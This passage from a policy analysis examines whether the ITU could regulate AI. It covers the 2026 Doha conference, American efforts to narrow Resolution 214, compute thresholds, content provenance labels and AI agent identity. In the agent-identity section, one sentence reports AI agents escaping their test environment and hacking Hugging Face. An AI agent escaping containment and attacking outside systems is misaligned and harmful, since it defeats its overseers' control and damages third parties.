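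These resolutions support a programme that has grown quickly. The ITU has more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in progress, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). One expert group is working on how to check speech quality, another on the environmental footprint of AI, and a third on security threats from AI agents and ways to establish an agent's identity. The total is a poor guide to the ITU's influence over AI companies, because much of the work concerns telephone and data networks and some of the publications are not standards.

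The best-known part of the programme is AI for Good, which the ITU has run since 2017 and which now has more than 50 UN partners. It promotes uses of AI in fields such as health, farming and disaster warnings, and runs competitions and training. Its 2026 summit and a related forum drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Such meetings can bring officials and companies together but cannot set rules for them. The ITU also helps to staff the UN's new AI panel and dialogue. In March 2026 its secretariat asked for more money for AI, and two months later the Council paid for some short-term staff out of savings.

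### Doha, November 2026

The latest plenipotentiary conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, with 179 member states present. There were six proposals to change Resolution 214. Five were modest: one each from the African, European and Arab groups, one from Australia, and a joint proposal from China, India and Viet Nam. The American proposal went further. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a critical opinion piece.

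This was part of a wider American effort to keep the organisation small. In its *Proposed updates to the ITU Strategic Plan (Resolution 71 Annex 1)* (2025), the United States had asked for wording about "preventing expansion of the core mission", and in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) it proposed leaving the whole Constitution and Convention unchanged. The EU's instructions were friendlier but also narrow. They supported the ITU's work with other UN agencies on beneficial uses of AI, provided the ITU stayed within its mandate, and opposed any increase in the basic unit of members' contributions.

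IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that members agreed by consensus to promote "secure and interoperable use of AI", develop AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. The ITU's summary still uses the term "artificial intelligence", so the American attempt to change the name seems to have failed. But the agreed priorities leave out limits and regulation, and that omission is most of what Washington wanted.

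The dispute over the 2012 treaty is harder to judge. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members had settled it, and at the end of November only authorised users could open the provisional texts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. CircleID also reports that 158 countries signed the final documents.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as ITU secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). In 2022 she had beaten a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. The United States and China both won seats on the new Council and each has a national on the Radio Regulations Board, while Russia has neither. Having an American at the head of the ITU does not make Washington more willing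 to widen the ITU's powers, since the US government was trying to narrow them at the conference that re-elected her.

### Whether the ITU could host limits on AI

The ITU's main advantage is that nearly every country belongs to it, including the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries except Taiwan. Its members can write binding rules and decide by vote, so Russia could not block a proposal on its own, as it can at Wassenaar, the export-control group. ITU staff also know how to run technical negotiations between governments and companies.

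Many developing countries support a larger role for the ITU, where each has one vote, but they have mostly asked for access to AI and help in using it. African governments that objected to discriminatory access in 2024 might well see a cap on computing power as another form of discrimination. Majority support for more AI work at the ITU therefore does not mean majority support for limits. The Dubai conference also showed that a majority can do little if the countries with the most important companies stay out.

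The ITU Constitution provides a weak legal basis for binding AI rules. It defines telecommunication as sending or receiving signals, writing, images, sounds "or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means, where "intelligence" means information. A chatbot's answers travel over a network, so members could argue that rules on how they travel fall within the ITU's scope. Training a model inside a data centre is much further from the definition, even though the chips there exchange a lot of data.

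Members could amend the ITU's Constitution to cover AI. If all 179 delegations in Doha had been entitled to vote, an amendment would have needed 120 votes. It would have bound only the countries that ratified it, and the United States opposed any amendment. A government that objected could also reduce its contribution, because each member chooses how many units of 318,000 Swiss francs it pays.

World radio conferences meet every three or four years, which is also too infrequent to keep a compute threshold current. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold in four years, so a threshold set at one conference would be far too high by the next. Members could delegate updates to an expert board, but the Radio Regulations Board applies rules that governments have already agreed and does not set new ones.

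As a host for limits on AI, the ITU does badly on most of the tests drawn from the HFC case. It has the membership, but it doesn't deal with the same firms, and it has no inspectors, trusted fund or penalty for staying out. American and European governments also want to keep it small, for different reasons. The US government currently opposes international AI regulation, while the EU regulates AI at home but doesn't want a telecommunications agency to become the place where governments control the internet. A change of president in Washington might therefore not be enough to give the ITU this role.

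### Labels for AI-made content and other narrow tasks

Standards for labelling AI-made pictures, video and sound fit the ITU much better. A program that makes an image can compute a short code from the file, sign it with a secret key, and attach the signature and a certificate showing whose key it is. Other software can then recompute the code, and if anyone has altered the image, it will not match the signed one. The most widely used scheme of this kind relies on an ITU standard for certificates that web browsers also use.

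Companies have a reason to agree on a format for labels on AI-made content, as satellite operators do on frequencies, because a label is useful only if other firms' software can read it. China has required such labels since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks. An ITU standard could gain legal force without a new treaty, since WTO rules require governments to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The ITU already works on this with other standards bodies, and their group first produced a policy paper and a technical paper on standards for detecting deepfakes.

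A screenshot removes a label's signed record, so a standard would also need watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the image itself. A forger can avoid the label altogether by using a published model. The standard would help people confirm that a picture comes from a particular source, but it would catch few fakes by determined forgers.

The ITU's work on identifying AI agents could become useful as more of them act across borders. If an agent carried a verified identity, a website could see which company was responsible for it and block the agent if necessary. But agents that escape their test environment, as those that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did, may not identify themselves. The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, opposes a larger role for the ITU in managing internet identifiers.

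The frequency register might also be a model for a list of large data centres. Governments could file each site's location, power supply and number of chips, and the ITU could publish the filings. Kenya files because an entry protects its satellite. Data centre owners would gain no such benefit from declaring their sites, but chip-exporting countries could give them a reason by selling advanced chips only to sites on the list. The ITU would then only have to keep the register, while the exporters or another body carried out inspections. Even this limited role would need the consent of the United States, which tried in Doha to bar the ITU from supporting AI regulation.
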